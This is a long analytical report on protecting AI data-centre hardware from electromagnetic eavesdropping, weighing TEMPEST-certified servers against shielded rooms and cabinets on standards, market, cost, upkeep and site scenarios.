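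MIL-STD-461 limits how much a machine disturbs nearby radios and other electronics, and tests whether outside signals disturb the machine. Like other interference tests, it does not check whether emissions vary with the data being processed. The laboratory also measures emissions with a bandwidth of only 100 kHz between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, whereas Kuhn's attacker uses a receiver with a bandwidth of 50 MHz.

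The peak reading from a short pulse rises in proportion to the receiver's bandwidth, so the attacker's reading could be up to 500 times (54 dB) higher than the laboratory's. A server could therefore pass the interference test comfortably and still emit pulses the attacker can read.

The metal case and filters that help a server pass MIL-STD-461 should also make TEMPEST certification easier. But a server described as "suitable for TEMPEST environments" may only be intended for use in a shielded room, so a buyer who needs a certified machine should ask for the TEMPEST certificate.

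### How governments manage without certified AI servers

A government office can separate the screen from the computer. ClearCube (2024) sells a Level I desktop set with a display, a keyboard, a mouse and a "zero client", a small box with no operating system, memory or storage of its own. The box connects over an encrypted link to a server or GPU computer elsewhere, so someone at an exposed desk can use a powerful machine that isn't in the same room.

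The data are readable only at the desk and the server. The desk needs certified equipment because it may be near a window or a public street. The server can go deep inside a controlled site or behind a shield, and one protected room can hold many servers. In a good enough location, many unmodified commercial devices meet Germany's limits.

Suppliers expect governments to run commercial GPU servers on secret data. Supermicro's *Accelerate Development with a RAG-Ready Infrastructure* offers US federal agencies AI systems that can draw on classified sources. VRLA Tech's *AI hardware for defense contractors* advertises rack servers with four to eight GPUs for classified work, and promotes their compliance with US defence cybersecurity and export rules and their ability to run without an outside network connection. Neither document mentions an emission certificate.

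Such marketing does not prove how any agency protects its servers, and agencies rarely publish those details. A server cut off from outside networks still radiates. If an agency processes classified data on one of these machines, the protection against eavesdropping has to come mainly from the room and the distance around the server.

Embassies and other sites that need certified equipment because they have little distance or space are also unlikely to house an AI cluster. AYON CyberSecurity recommends its workstation for foreign embassies, NATO sites and secure government facilities. An embassy that wants to use a large model can connect a certified terminal to a protected data centre in its home country.

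### What standards ask of AI companies

No rule requires most private AI companies to control emanations. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards, including the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings.

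The think tank suggests starting from NIST's baseline of controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI hardware needs. An operator who does this would have to add emission protection. NIST's full catalogue, SP 800-53, includes a control for electromagnetic leakage, PE-19, but none of NIST's standard baselines include it.

NIST's newest draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July as draft SP 800-239, analyses threats to the computing environment of an AI data centre but recommends no emission limits or shielding. It never mentions TEMPEST or emanations. It mentions side channels three times, as threats to virtual machines, shared hardware and the small controllers that manage servers remotely.

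Part of the reason is that Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building and the power and cooling systems to a separate initiative. If NIST addresses emanations there, it may well rely on walls and filters to contain them, which would create demand for shielded rooms but little for certified servers. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September, so a later version may differ.

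The SL5 draft standard covers emanations but is ambiguous about certified equipment, so a server maker could not safely count on it to bring future orders.

AI companies could buy certified servers voluntarily. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts, gives a reason to expect that they will buy too few. A company does not bear all the harm from a breach, because some of it falls on national security and on its competitors. IAPS also calls side-channel attacks a neglected threat and says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them.

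### A small market with restricted entry

The market for certified equipment is small and mostly governmental. The NSA described the products on its Level I list as being for government entities and their contractors to use on classified information. Germany considers new products only if a federal authority needs them.

Eurotempest, which calls itself Europe's leading supplier, says it has delivered more than 40,000 certified products in 30 countries. If that is the total since the company started in 2008, it averages about 2,200 a year, including small items such as office peripherals. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers if each holds eight, so one large AI company could order more certified servers at once than the number of products Eurotempest delivers in five years at that average.

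The current market is small partly because few buyers ask for certificates. AYON CyberSecurity says it has products tested and certified as individual customers require. A maker that works this way has little reason to certify an AI server before someone orders one.

Companies are also slow to enter the business. The emission limits are classified, and the Council of the European Union requires an accredited company to have cleared staff, secure premises and approved IT systems. The Council expects an authority to need "some years" to gain enough confidence in a company to let it certify its own Level A prototypes.

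These rules help explain why a mainstream server maker would leave certification to specialists, but not why the specialists have ignored AI servers. Eurotempest can already certify its own products at every NATO and EU level. Spectrum Control works with large manufacturers and offers custom designs with fast turnaround.

Export rules shrink the market further. The Council generally restricts the sale of Level A and B equipment outside the EU, and a company with branches in several member states may need more than one national authority to agree to a sale. Even inside the EU, a member state can refuse a company's own certificate unless that state's national authority has endorsed it. But these rules still allow sales to NATO and EU governments, so they can't be the main reason such servers are rarely sold.

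### Testing time against yearly generations

Neither the makers nor the authorities cited here publish how long it takes to certify a server or how much more a certified server costs than the ordinary version, so a buyer has to ask for a quotation. BSI's 2020 list gives some evidence of how long certification takes, because it dates each test.

Nvidia launched the GTX 1660 Super graphics card at the end of October 2019. By February 2020, a German laboratory had tested two Dell computers with that card, one for Zone 1 and one for Zone 2. The tests were therefore finished within about four months of the card's launch, including the time the customer took to choose and order the computers.

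Approval numbers on the list also appear to contain a date. If they do, one laboratory tested five servers from Dell, HPE and Supermicro on the five working days from 4 to 8 November 2019. This suggests that testing a commercial server for a zone can be routine, although the dates do not show how long the laboratory spent preparing.

Level A takes more work because the maker may have to redesign the case, power input and vents, then test again after each change. Eurotempest says it tries to avoid "lengthy technical development cycles" by choosing commercial products that need few alterations. That approach works less well if every powerful AI server has large vents, heavy power cables and fast copper links.

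NVIDIA releases new AI hardware about once a year. Blackwell Ultra racks arrived in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026, and the Kyber rack is due in the second half of 2027. If certification took a year, a certified Rubin rack would reach customers at about the same time as Kyber. If it took four months, the certified rack would be the newest model for about eight months. Testing time is therefore a plausible obstacle to Level A certification and a weaker one to zone approvals.

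A whole rack might also be too large for an ordinary TEMPEST laboratory. To test a Vera Rubin rack at its full 227 kW, the laboratory would need coolant pipes and at least three sets of 100-amp filters on its shielded test room. It would also have to keep electromagnetic noise from the pumps and power supply below the emission limits. Testing one eight-GPU server would be much easier to arrange.

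### Frozen configurations and frequent repairs

Certificates that apply to one exact configuration are poorly suited to AI clusters. An older example from VITA Technologies shows how narrow a certificate can be. Themis, a maker of rugged servers, offered models with dual-core or quad-core processors and said they could meet Zone 2 emission requirements without a separate shielded rack. But the systems certified for Zone 2 had dual-core processors.

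Repairs are a bigger problem than the initial choice of parts. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware failures in very large AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly. Under Germany's rules, even replacing a failed part with another of an approved type requires a short emission test. A data centre that replaced one part a day would need about 365 of these tests a year, and one that replaced a part every hour would need almost 9,000.

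An operator could do fewer tests by leaving failed servers switched off and repairing them in batches, or could train its own staff to do the tests if the authority agreed. A smaller installation would have far fewer failures. The configuration rules are well documented, but they matter most for large clusters and do not prevent a government office from having a certified server.

### The chip maker's influence

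A specialist rebuilding an AI server depends on the company that designed it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have less bargaining power because only a few companies supply AI hardware. A desktop PC is easier to adapt because the specialist can choose from many interchangeable cases, power supplies and motherboards. In an NVL72 rack, the trays, power bars, coolant pipes and copper links all have to fit NVIDIA's design.

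The rebuilder may also need information that the chip maker keeps private, such as which signals inside the machine carry secret data. IAPS says proprietary designs make AI hardware hard for independent researchers to study. Holding every emission below the limit would avoid some of the work of identifying the signals that carry secret data, but would probably require more suppression.

Warranties may be another obstacle, because a manufacturer might refuse to repair a server if a new case or filter changed its airflow or power supply. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a policy on emission modifications, so a buyer should settle warranty coverage in the contract. Spectrum Control's work with large PC makers shows that a manufacturer may cooperate on such modifications if it sees a market for them.

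### Heat explains only the largest machines

Heat makes some designs impractical, such as a low-emission version of the air-cooled DGX B200 in a box of the same size. Liquid cooling should remove that limit.

A smaller AI server should fit within the limits of air cooling. An H200 NVL card draws up to 600 watts, so a server with two of them might draw about 2 kW, while a 4U low-emission box can remove about 4 kW of heat. Yet nobody appears to advertise a certified server this small either, which suggests that weak demand matters more than heat.

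### What would make a certified rack worth selling

A large order would spread the cost of development over many racks. Suppose that redesigning an AI rack and getting it approved costs $20 million, an illustrative figure, and that an ordinary rack costs $4 million, as MIRI assumes.

| Racks ordered | Development cost per rack | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4 million | 100% |
| 100 | $200,000 | 5% |
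| 1,000 | $20,000 | 0.5% |

The filters, gaskets and individual tests would cost extra. Even so, an order for 100 racks could make the development cost tolerable. Those racks would hold only 7,200 GPUs, while frontier AI developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to IAPS. The order would have to come early, before the next generation made the rack less attractive. The maker would also need approved substitutes for parts likely to fail or go out of production.

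A security standard could create such an order. IAPS argues that a standard for AI data centres would let governments set requirements for what they buy and export, and let companies prove their security to customers and insurers. Manufacturers would have a reason to sell certified servers if the standard limited the emissions of each server. If it instead limited the signal outside the building, most operators could meet it with a shielded room.

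Certified racks would also suit customers who cannot build a shielded room, such as a government agency that rents space in a data centre. They could protect against a receiver hidden in the same hall, although the agency would still have to control any power cables and cooling pipes it shared with other tenants.

A government could start with a much smaller purchase by paying a laboratory to test one current eight-GPU server for Zone 2 or 3, as German laboratories have done for many ordinary servers. If the server passed with few changes, other agencies could buy the same configuration. If it failed, the results would show which emissions need suppressing and how much a certified version might cost.

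## Cost, assurance and upkeep of the two routes compared

Shielding costs less than certification in all but the smallest installations, because the owner pays for a shield once but pays for certified servers with every new generation of hardware. On the assumptions below, shielded cabinets are cheapest for up to about 20 servers, and a shielded room is cheapest above that number. Certification gives better protection against a receiver hidden beside the machines. A private company can test a room more easily than a certified server, and the result stays valid when the servers change.

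### The break-even calculation

Suppose an owner runs *N* servers at a price *p* each, and certified versions cost a fraction *m* more. If the owner buys new servers every *T* years, the extra cost of certification over *L* years is:

$$C = N \cdot p \cdot m \cdot \frac{L}{T}$$

A room has a fixed cost *K* for design, doors and testing, plus a cost *v* for each server's share of the walls, filters and cooling openings. Small rooms are therefore expensive for their size. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, a guide from a builder of secure rooms, warns that cutting a room from 600 to 300 square feet does not halve its price. A room costs less than certification when the number of servers is greater than:

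$$N^{*} = \frac{K}{p \cdot m \cdot L/T - v}$$

If the bottom line is zero or negative, certification is cheaper at any size.

Makers do not publish how much certification adds to a server's price, or full prices for shielded rooms, so most of the inputs here are assumptions. The ten-year period comes from UFGS, the US military's series of construction templates, which recommends bolted rooms for a service life of ten years or less.

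| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server, *p* | $400,000 | Slightly less than eight GPUs' share of MIRI's $4 million rack |
| Certification premium, *m* | 30% | Assumed |
| Period, *L* | 10 years | UFGS |
| Time between new servers, *T* | 5 years | Assumed |
| Fixed cost of a room, *K* | $600,000 | Assumed: $400,000 to build and test, plus 5% of that a year for upkeep |
| Room cost per server, *v* | $9,000 | Assumed: $6,000 to build, plus the same rate of upkeep |
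| Cabinet for four servers | $150,000 | Assumed: $100,000 to buy, plus the same rate of upkeep |

With these figures, a room becomes cheaper than certification at three servers. The total extra costs over ten years are:

| Route | 4 servers | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Certified servers | $960,000 | $240 million |
| Shielded cabinets | $150,000 | $37.5 million |
| Shielded room | $636,000 | $9.6 million |

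Five cabinets cost slightly less than a room for the same 20 servers, but six cost slightly more than a room for 24. For 1,000 servers, a room adds 1.2% to the $800 million spent on hardware, so certified servers would be cheaper only if their premium were below 1.2%. For four servers, certification would be cheaper than a room at a premium below about 20%, but cheaper than a cabinet only at a premium below about 5%.

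The premium and the refresh interval both have a large effect on the result. This table gives the smallest number of servers for which a room is cheaper than certification:

| Premium | One purchase in 10 years | New servers every 5 years | New servers every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 20 | 9 |
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 30% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The room's price matters less for a large cluster. If all the room's costs tripled, the break-even point at a 30% premium and a five-year refresh would rise from three servers to nine. A room for 1,000 servers would then cost $28.8 million, still far below $240 million.

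An owner may not need either route. The US Air Force manual *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) told security offices to start with cheaper measures, such as distance, filters and keeping sensitive equipment away from outgoing wires. An office could choose shielding or certified equipment only if a study showed that these measures would cost more or could not contain the signals. The manual's detailed rules may have changed since 2001, but an AI company could usefully begin with the same comparison.

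### Upkeep

The calculation leaves out the cost of maintaining certified servers, which the US Air Force put at about ten times that of ordinary equipment. If maintaining an ordinary server costs 2% of its price each year, or $8,000, maintaining a certified one would cost $80,000 a year. Over ten years the difference would be $720,000 per server, three times the assumed premium, and a shielded room would be cheaper even for a single server.

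That multiple comes from a time when most certified equipment was for offices, and it may be too high for a $400,000 server. Much of the extra cost probably pays for people and paperwork, and that expense does not rise in proportion to the machine's price. If maintenance cost only twice as much as usual, the break-even point would be two servers.

The Air Force's rules for certified equipment show where its costs come from. Technicians needed a security clearance and training on the specific product. The supplier had to provide a maintenance manual and guarantee critical spare parts for the life of the equipment. As in Germany, installing an unapproved part ended the certification. The Air Force also controlled the disposal of certified equipment, even after it lost its certificate, to stop the suppression technology from spreading. An AI company under similar rules might be unable to sell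 its old servers freely.

A room needs frequent attention too, but most of the work is simple. The Air Force suggested inspecting doors that have contact fingers daily if they are used more than ten times a day, and weekly otherwise. It also suggested monthly checks of filters and air ducts, a yearly leak test of joints and panels, and a full attenuation test every three years. The Canadian criteria set the interval for the full test at five years. Staff can clean a door's contact surfaces with steel wool and straighten bent fingers with a wide screwdriver. They should clean air vents in place, because a good radio joint is hard to restore once a vent has been removed.

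Doors wear fastest. NAVFAC requires the contractor to guarantee a door's moving parts for one year or 50,000 openings. A door opened 20 times a day would reach 50,000 openings in almost seven years, and one opened 100 times a day in about 16 months. In its template, NAVFAC tells designers not to accept doors tested for fewer than 50,000 openings without consulting it, but the template's closure test requires only 5,000, so a buyer should put the higher figure in the contract.

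Spare parts reduce the time a damaged shield stays open. NAVFAC asks for two years' supply of door parts, spare gaskets equal to twice the number installed, and 10% spares for each type of filter. Armag's *Shielded Facility FAQ* says the company's factory-made rooms need very little maintenance, with door hinges greased two or three times a year, or monthly in harsh climates. However, Armag sells these rooms, and the seals still need to be checked. UFGS says that bolted rooms need more maintenance than welded ones, so an owner who expects to stay for decades has a reason to pay for welding.

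### How each route fails

A fault in a room's shield can expose every server inside. If a cart bends the contact fingers on the door of a 60 dB room and the shielding there drops to 20 dB, the field from every server becomes 100 times as strong outside the door. An unfiltered cable through the wall has a similar effect.

Many of these faults come from people working on something other than the shield. *In Compliance Magazine* describes ceilings where other trades hang pipes, ducts and cable trays from threaded rods, making hundreds or even thousands of holes in the shield. It recommends that any service the room doesn't use be routed around it.

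A fault in one certified server does not affect the others, but this advantage shrinks as the number of servers grows. If each server has a 1% chance of an unnoticed fault at any time, the chance that at least one of four is leaking is about 4%. Among 1,000 servers, about ten would be leaking on average. Many machines in an AI cluster hold the same weights or use the same keys, so an attacker may need only one leaking server.

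An attacker would still have to get close enough to a faulty server and separate its signal from the rest. But the owner would have to find ten faults among 1,000 closed boxes, using special instruments and secret limits. A shielded room has one barrier to check, and NAVFAC has builders leave test leads permanently attached to the corners of the shield so that staff can later repeat the sniffer test on any seam they can reach.

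Certified servers have an advantage in power filtering. The US Air Force warned that large filters often perform much worse than specified once installed, partly because of poor grounding. It preferred a filter designed for each piece of equipment, because the current is lower and the designer knows the electrical load. The maker of a certified server can design its filter this way and test the two together, whereas a shielded room's filters must handle whatever the owner plugs in. The room's owner should therefore measure the filters after installation, with the servers running.

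### A receiver inside the room

Certified servers limit what a receiver hidden inside the room can pick up, which a room shield does not. If a certified server gives off signals 60 dB weaker than an ordinary one, a receiver in the next rack also gets a signal roughly 60 dB weaker. A shielded cabinet has a similar effect while its door is closed.

This protection has limits. A receiver 10 cm from a server picks up a field at least 10 times as strong as it would at one metre, and up to 1,000 times as strong in the near field. Someone who can open the server can put a sensor on a board inside, bypassing the case and its filters. The Air Force recognised that spies might modify equipment during shipping, storage or repair, but considered it too expensive to fully control the equipment throughout its life.

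A shielded room makes it harder for a hidden receiver's recordings to leave. The device can't send them by radio if the shield works at its frequency, so someone has to carry the device out, or it has to send them over the network or the power line. The room also blocks deliberate transmissions by malicious software, which a certificate may not cover. With either route, an owner worried about hidden receivers needs searches at the door and control over repairs.

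### Certificates for thousands of machines

A certificate for one model remains good evidence about each machine's own emissions, as long as every unit passes its short test. The certificate therefore still matters when only one machine is processing a secret, because the other machines don't strengthen that machine's signal and may help hide it. The US Air Force recommended running several machines at once to help hide the signal, though it called this "an aid but not a solution".

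The certificate is much weaker evidence about signals that many machines share, such as the rhythm of a training run. When the fields of 1,000 machines add in step, the total is up to 60 dB stronger than the field of one machine. This might increase an attacker's range only about tenfold, because the signals that add in step are slow and fade quickly in their near field, which extends for more than two kilometres at 20 kHz. In the far field, the same increase in strength could extend the range 1,000-fold. The shared power supply is a more serious problem, because the machines' currents add up there and can travel a long way along the wires.

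Small differences between units also matter in a large order. If emissions are normally distributed with a mean 6 dB below the limit and a standard deviation of 3 dB, about 23 in 1,000 machines exceed the limit. The short test should catch most of them, but it usually repeats only part of the full test.

The best evidence for a large cluster comes from testing the whole site with the machines running. The Air Force distinguished between laboratory tests and facility tests. Laboratory results generally apply wherever the equipment is used, while facility tests look for revealing signals outside the area the owner controls. A facility test would detect the combined signal of 1,000 machines, but its results are valid only until the owner changes the equipment or layout, which an AI company may do every few weeks. A practical compromise is to test the site after each new generation of hardware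 and monitor the power line continuously.

### Who can approve a private site

A private AI company may have nobody to accredit it. In the Air Force's system, a government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority had to approve any plan to use shielding or certified equipment. A local security office then inspected and certified the result, and each system needed a new assessment at least every three years. These officials were responsible for government systems that handled classified information, not for a private company's model weights.

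A company that works for the military can get its requirements from its customer. US defence purchasing rules require the office that needs the protection to specify the TEMPEST standard, the acceptance checks and the date until which the accreditation counts as current. NAVFAC urges designers to consult the technical authority before they start, because otherwise they may pay for unnecessary protection or leave out something essential.

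A company without a government customer can prove a shielded room's protection much more easily than a certified server's. It can hire an independent laboratory to measure the room's attenuation by IEEE 299, a civilian test method, and can publish the result or show it to an insurer. It cannot check a server against NATO's or the NSA's emission limits, because those limits are secret. The laboratory's report would not be an official accreditation, but RAND's Security Level 5 does not require one.

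### The best case for each route

Certification is most valuable where the owner has little control over the building or the people in it. The protection is built into the machine, so it works as soon as staff plug it in, moves with the machine to a new site, and does not depend on people closing a door. An agency can also rely on a government authority that has seen the secret limits. These advantages would justify a high price for one or two machines, if certified AI servers were on sale.

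Shielded cabinets let an owner add protection one rack at a time. The US Air Force treated equipment enclosed to meet Level I of the US test standard as equivalent to certified equipment, and exempted it from the three-year retest that rooms needed. A cabinet tested with its contents could therefore provide most of the benefits of certification without redesigning the server. The exemption seems generous for a cabinet with a door, since the door's gaskets wear just as a shielded room's do.

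The main argument for a shielded room is that the same barrier protects whatever equipment is installed later, including machines whose emissions nobody has studied. The Air Force recommended shielding for systems so large and complex that applying all the separate measures would be impossible or extremely expensive, a description that fits an AI cluster well.

### A few servers in an ordinary office

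An attacker might rent the office next door, so distance gives little protection. The Air Force warned that ordinary equipment could create serious hazards in a building with less than 20 metres of controlled space around it.

For up to four servers, a shielded cabinet is the obvious choice on cost. It has to provide more than the 60 dB of shielding that Kuhn calculated for an attacker 30 metres away, because an attacker here may be only a metre or two from the wall. Heat may force the owner to use several cabinets or order one with liquid cooling, and either would cost more than the table assumes. Even at twice the assumed price, cabinets for four servers would cost $300,000 over ten years, less than half as much as a room.

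A company should also ask whether the servers need to be in the office, since a certified terminal connected to machines at a better site avoids most of the problem.

### A rented cage in a shared data centre

Other tenants may have equipment a metre away, beside, above or below the cage. These tenants also share the cage's power and cooling. The US Air Force wanted at least one metre of controlled space around a shielded room, or three metres where the threat was high. In a cage measuring 4 by 5 metres, leaving one metre on every side reduces the usable area from 20 m² to 6 m².

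A short lease weakens the case for a shielded room. If the tenant leaves after five years and abandons the room, its fixed cost is about $500,000 instead of $600,000, but it has protected only one generation of servers, so the break-even point rises from three servers to five. A demountable room keeps more of its value, although the tenant has to pay to move and retest it.

Shielded cabinets suit this site better because they take up less space and the tenant can take them to the next site. Each needs its own power filters and properly treated coolant pipes, since the tenant does not control where the wires and pipes go. This is also the site where certified servers would be most useful to a commercial buyer. They would need to be Level I or Level A machines, because the shared wiring makes conducted leaks a concern.

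### A single-owner campus with a guarded perimeter

Distance provides some of the protection. The Air Force accepted ordinary equipment in buildings with more than 100 metres of controlled space if the owner also followed its rules for wires and pipes. It credited a 20 cm reinforced concrete wall with about 12 dB of attenuation, although BSI does not regard concrete as a significant obstacle.

Kuhn's calculation suggests that 100 metres of distance is not enough protection against a well-equipped attacker. He recommended 60 dB of shielding against an attacker 30 metres away, and at 300 metres the hall would still need about 40 dB. A modest shield around the hall would provide that, so the owner would not need the 100 dB specified in NSA 94-106.

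Power lines to AI hardware need extra care. The Air Force waived several protections for a power line if it stayed inside the controlled area until it reached a point with an average load above 100 kilovolt-amperes and a voltage of at least 10,000 volts. The rule probably assumes that many unrelated loads hide the signal of one computer. But a single AI rack can now draw more than 100 kW, and in a large training cluster most of the load may rise and fall together. A campus could therefore meet this rule while its supply line still revealed the pattern of a training run's power use. Smoothing the load with batteries or software would protect against this better than adding metal to the walls.

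For 1,000 servers on such a site, certification would add a large cost for little benefit. The money would be better spent on a 50 to 60 dB shield, fibre for all data lines and a test at the perimeter.

### A mobile or overseas site

An owner abroad may not be allowed to search the surroundings. The Air Force counted an area on a foreign base as controlled only if its staff could enter with no more than an hour's notice. An embassy or a leased building might have no controlled space beyond its own walls.

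Factory-built containers are one option, but many cannot cool much AI hardware. Adamo Security sells a 20-foot container for up to four server racks with five tons (about 17.6 kW) of cooling, enough for one DGX B200 at full power with about 3 kW to spare. The company says the container meets the minimum TEMPEST recommendations of ICD 705, which sets no figure in decibels. The standard network connection is a shielded copper cable, so a buyer who wants strong shielding should ask for fibre.

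Moving a shield can also damage it. *RFI Attenuating Materials and Structures*, a 1969 study for the US Air Force by Cowdell, Hupp and O'Leary, found that the construction methods then used for portable and permanent shelters were satisfactory at lower levels of attenuation but inadequate at high ones. Modern joints are better, but an owner should still test a container after every move. The servers lose the container's protection if staff unload them and run them in a nearby tent or building. The Air Force treated any such installation as a fixed site after 60 days.

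Certified servers would suit these sites best, because they need no shielded room and the sites have few machines. Until someone sells such servers, the closest substitute is a liquid-cooled server in a compact shielded cabinet, with the two tested as one unit.

### Combined designs

An owner can shield all the servers modestly and add stronger shielding for the machines that hold the most valuable keys. Suppose a 60 dB room contains 1,000 AI servers and two 60 dB cabinets for key storage. If a damaged door reduces the room's shielding to 20 dB, the key-storage machines still have about 80 dB, as long as no cable or pipe bypasses both shields. At the assumed price, the cabinets add $300,000 to the room's $9.6 million cost. They could cost less, because key-storage machines fit into the low-power cabinets already on sale.

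The owner could reduce the risk to keys in use on the AI servers by keeping the master keys in the cabinets and giving each server only short-lived keys for the files it needs. An attacker who picked up one of those keys could then read only a few files.

Certified equipment can protect data handled outside a shielded room. The US Air Force did not allow cryptographic equipment inside shielded enclosures, probably because an encryption device needs a line to the outside, which could also carry other signals out. Under that rule, the devices that encrypt traffic leaving an AI cluster would sit outside the shield, and using certified devices would protect the unencrypted data passing through them. Certified screens and terminals could likewise protect data used by staff outside the room. Unlike certified AI servers, certified network equipment and terminals are already on the market.
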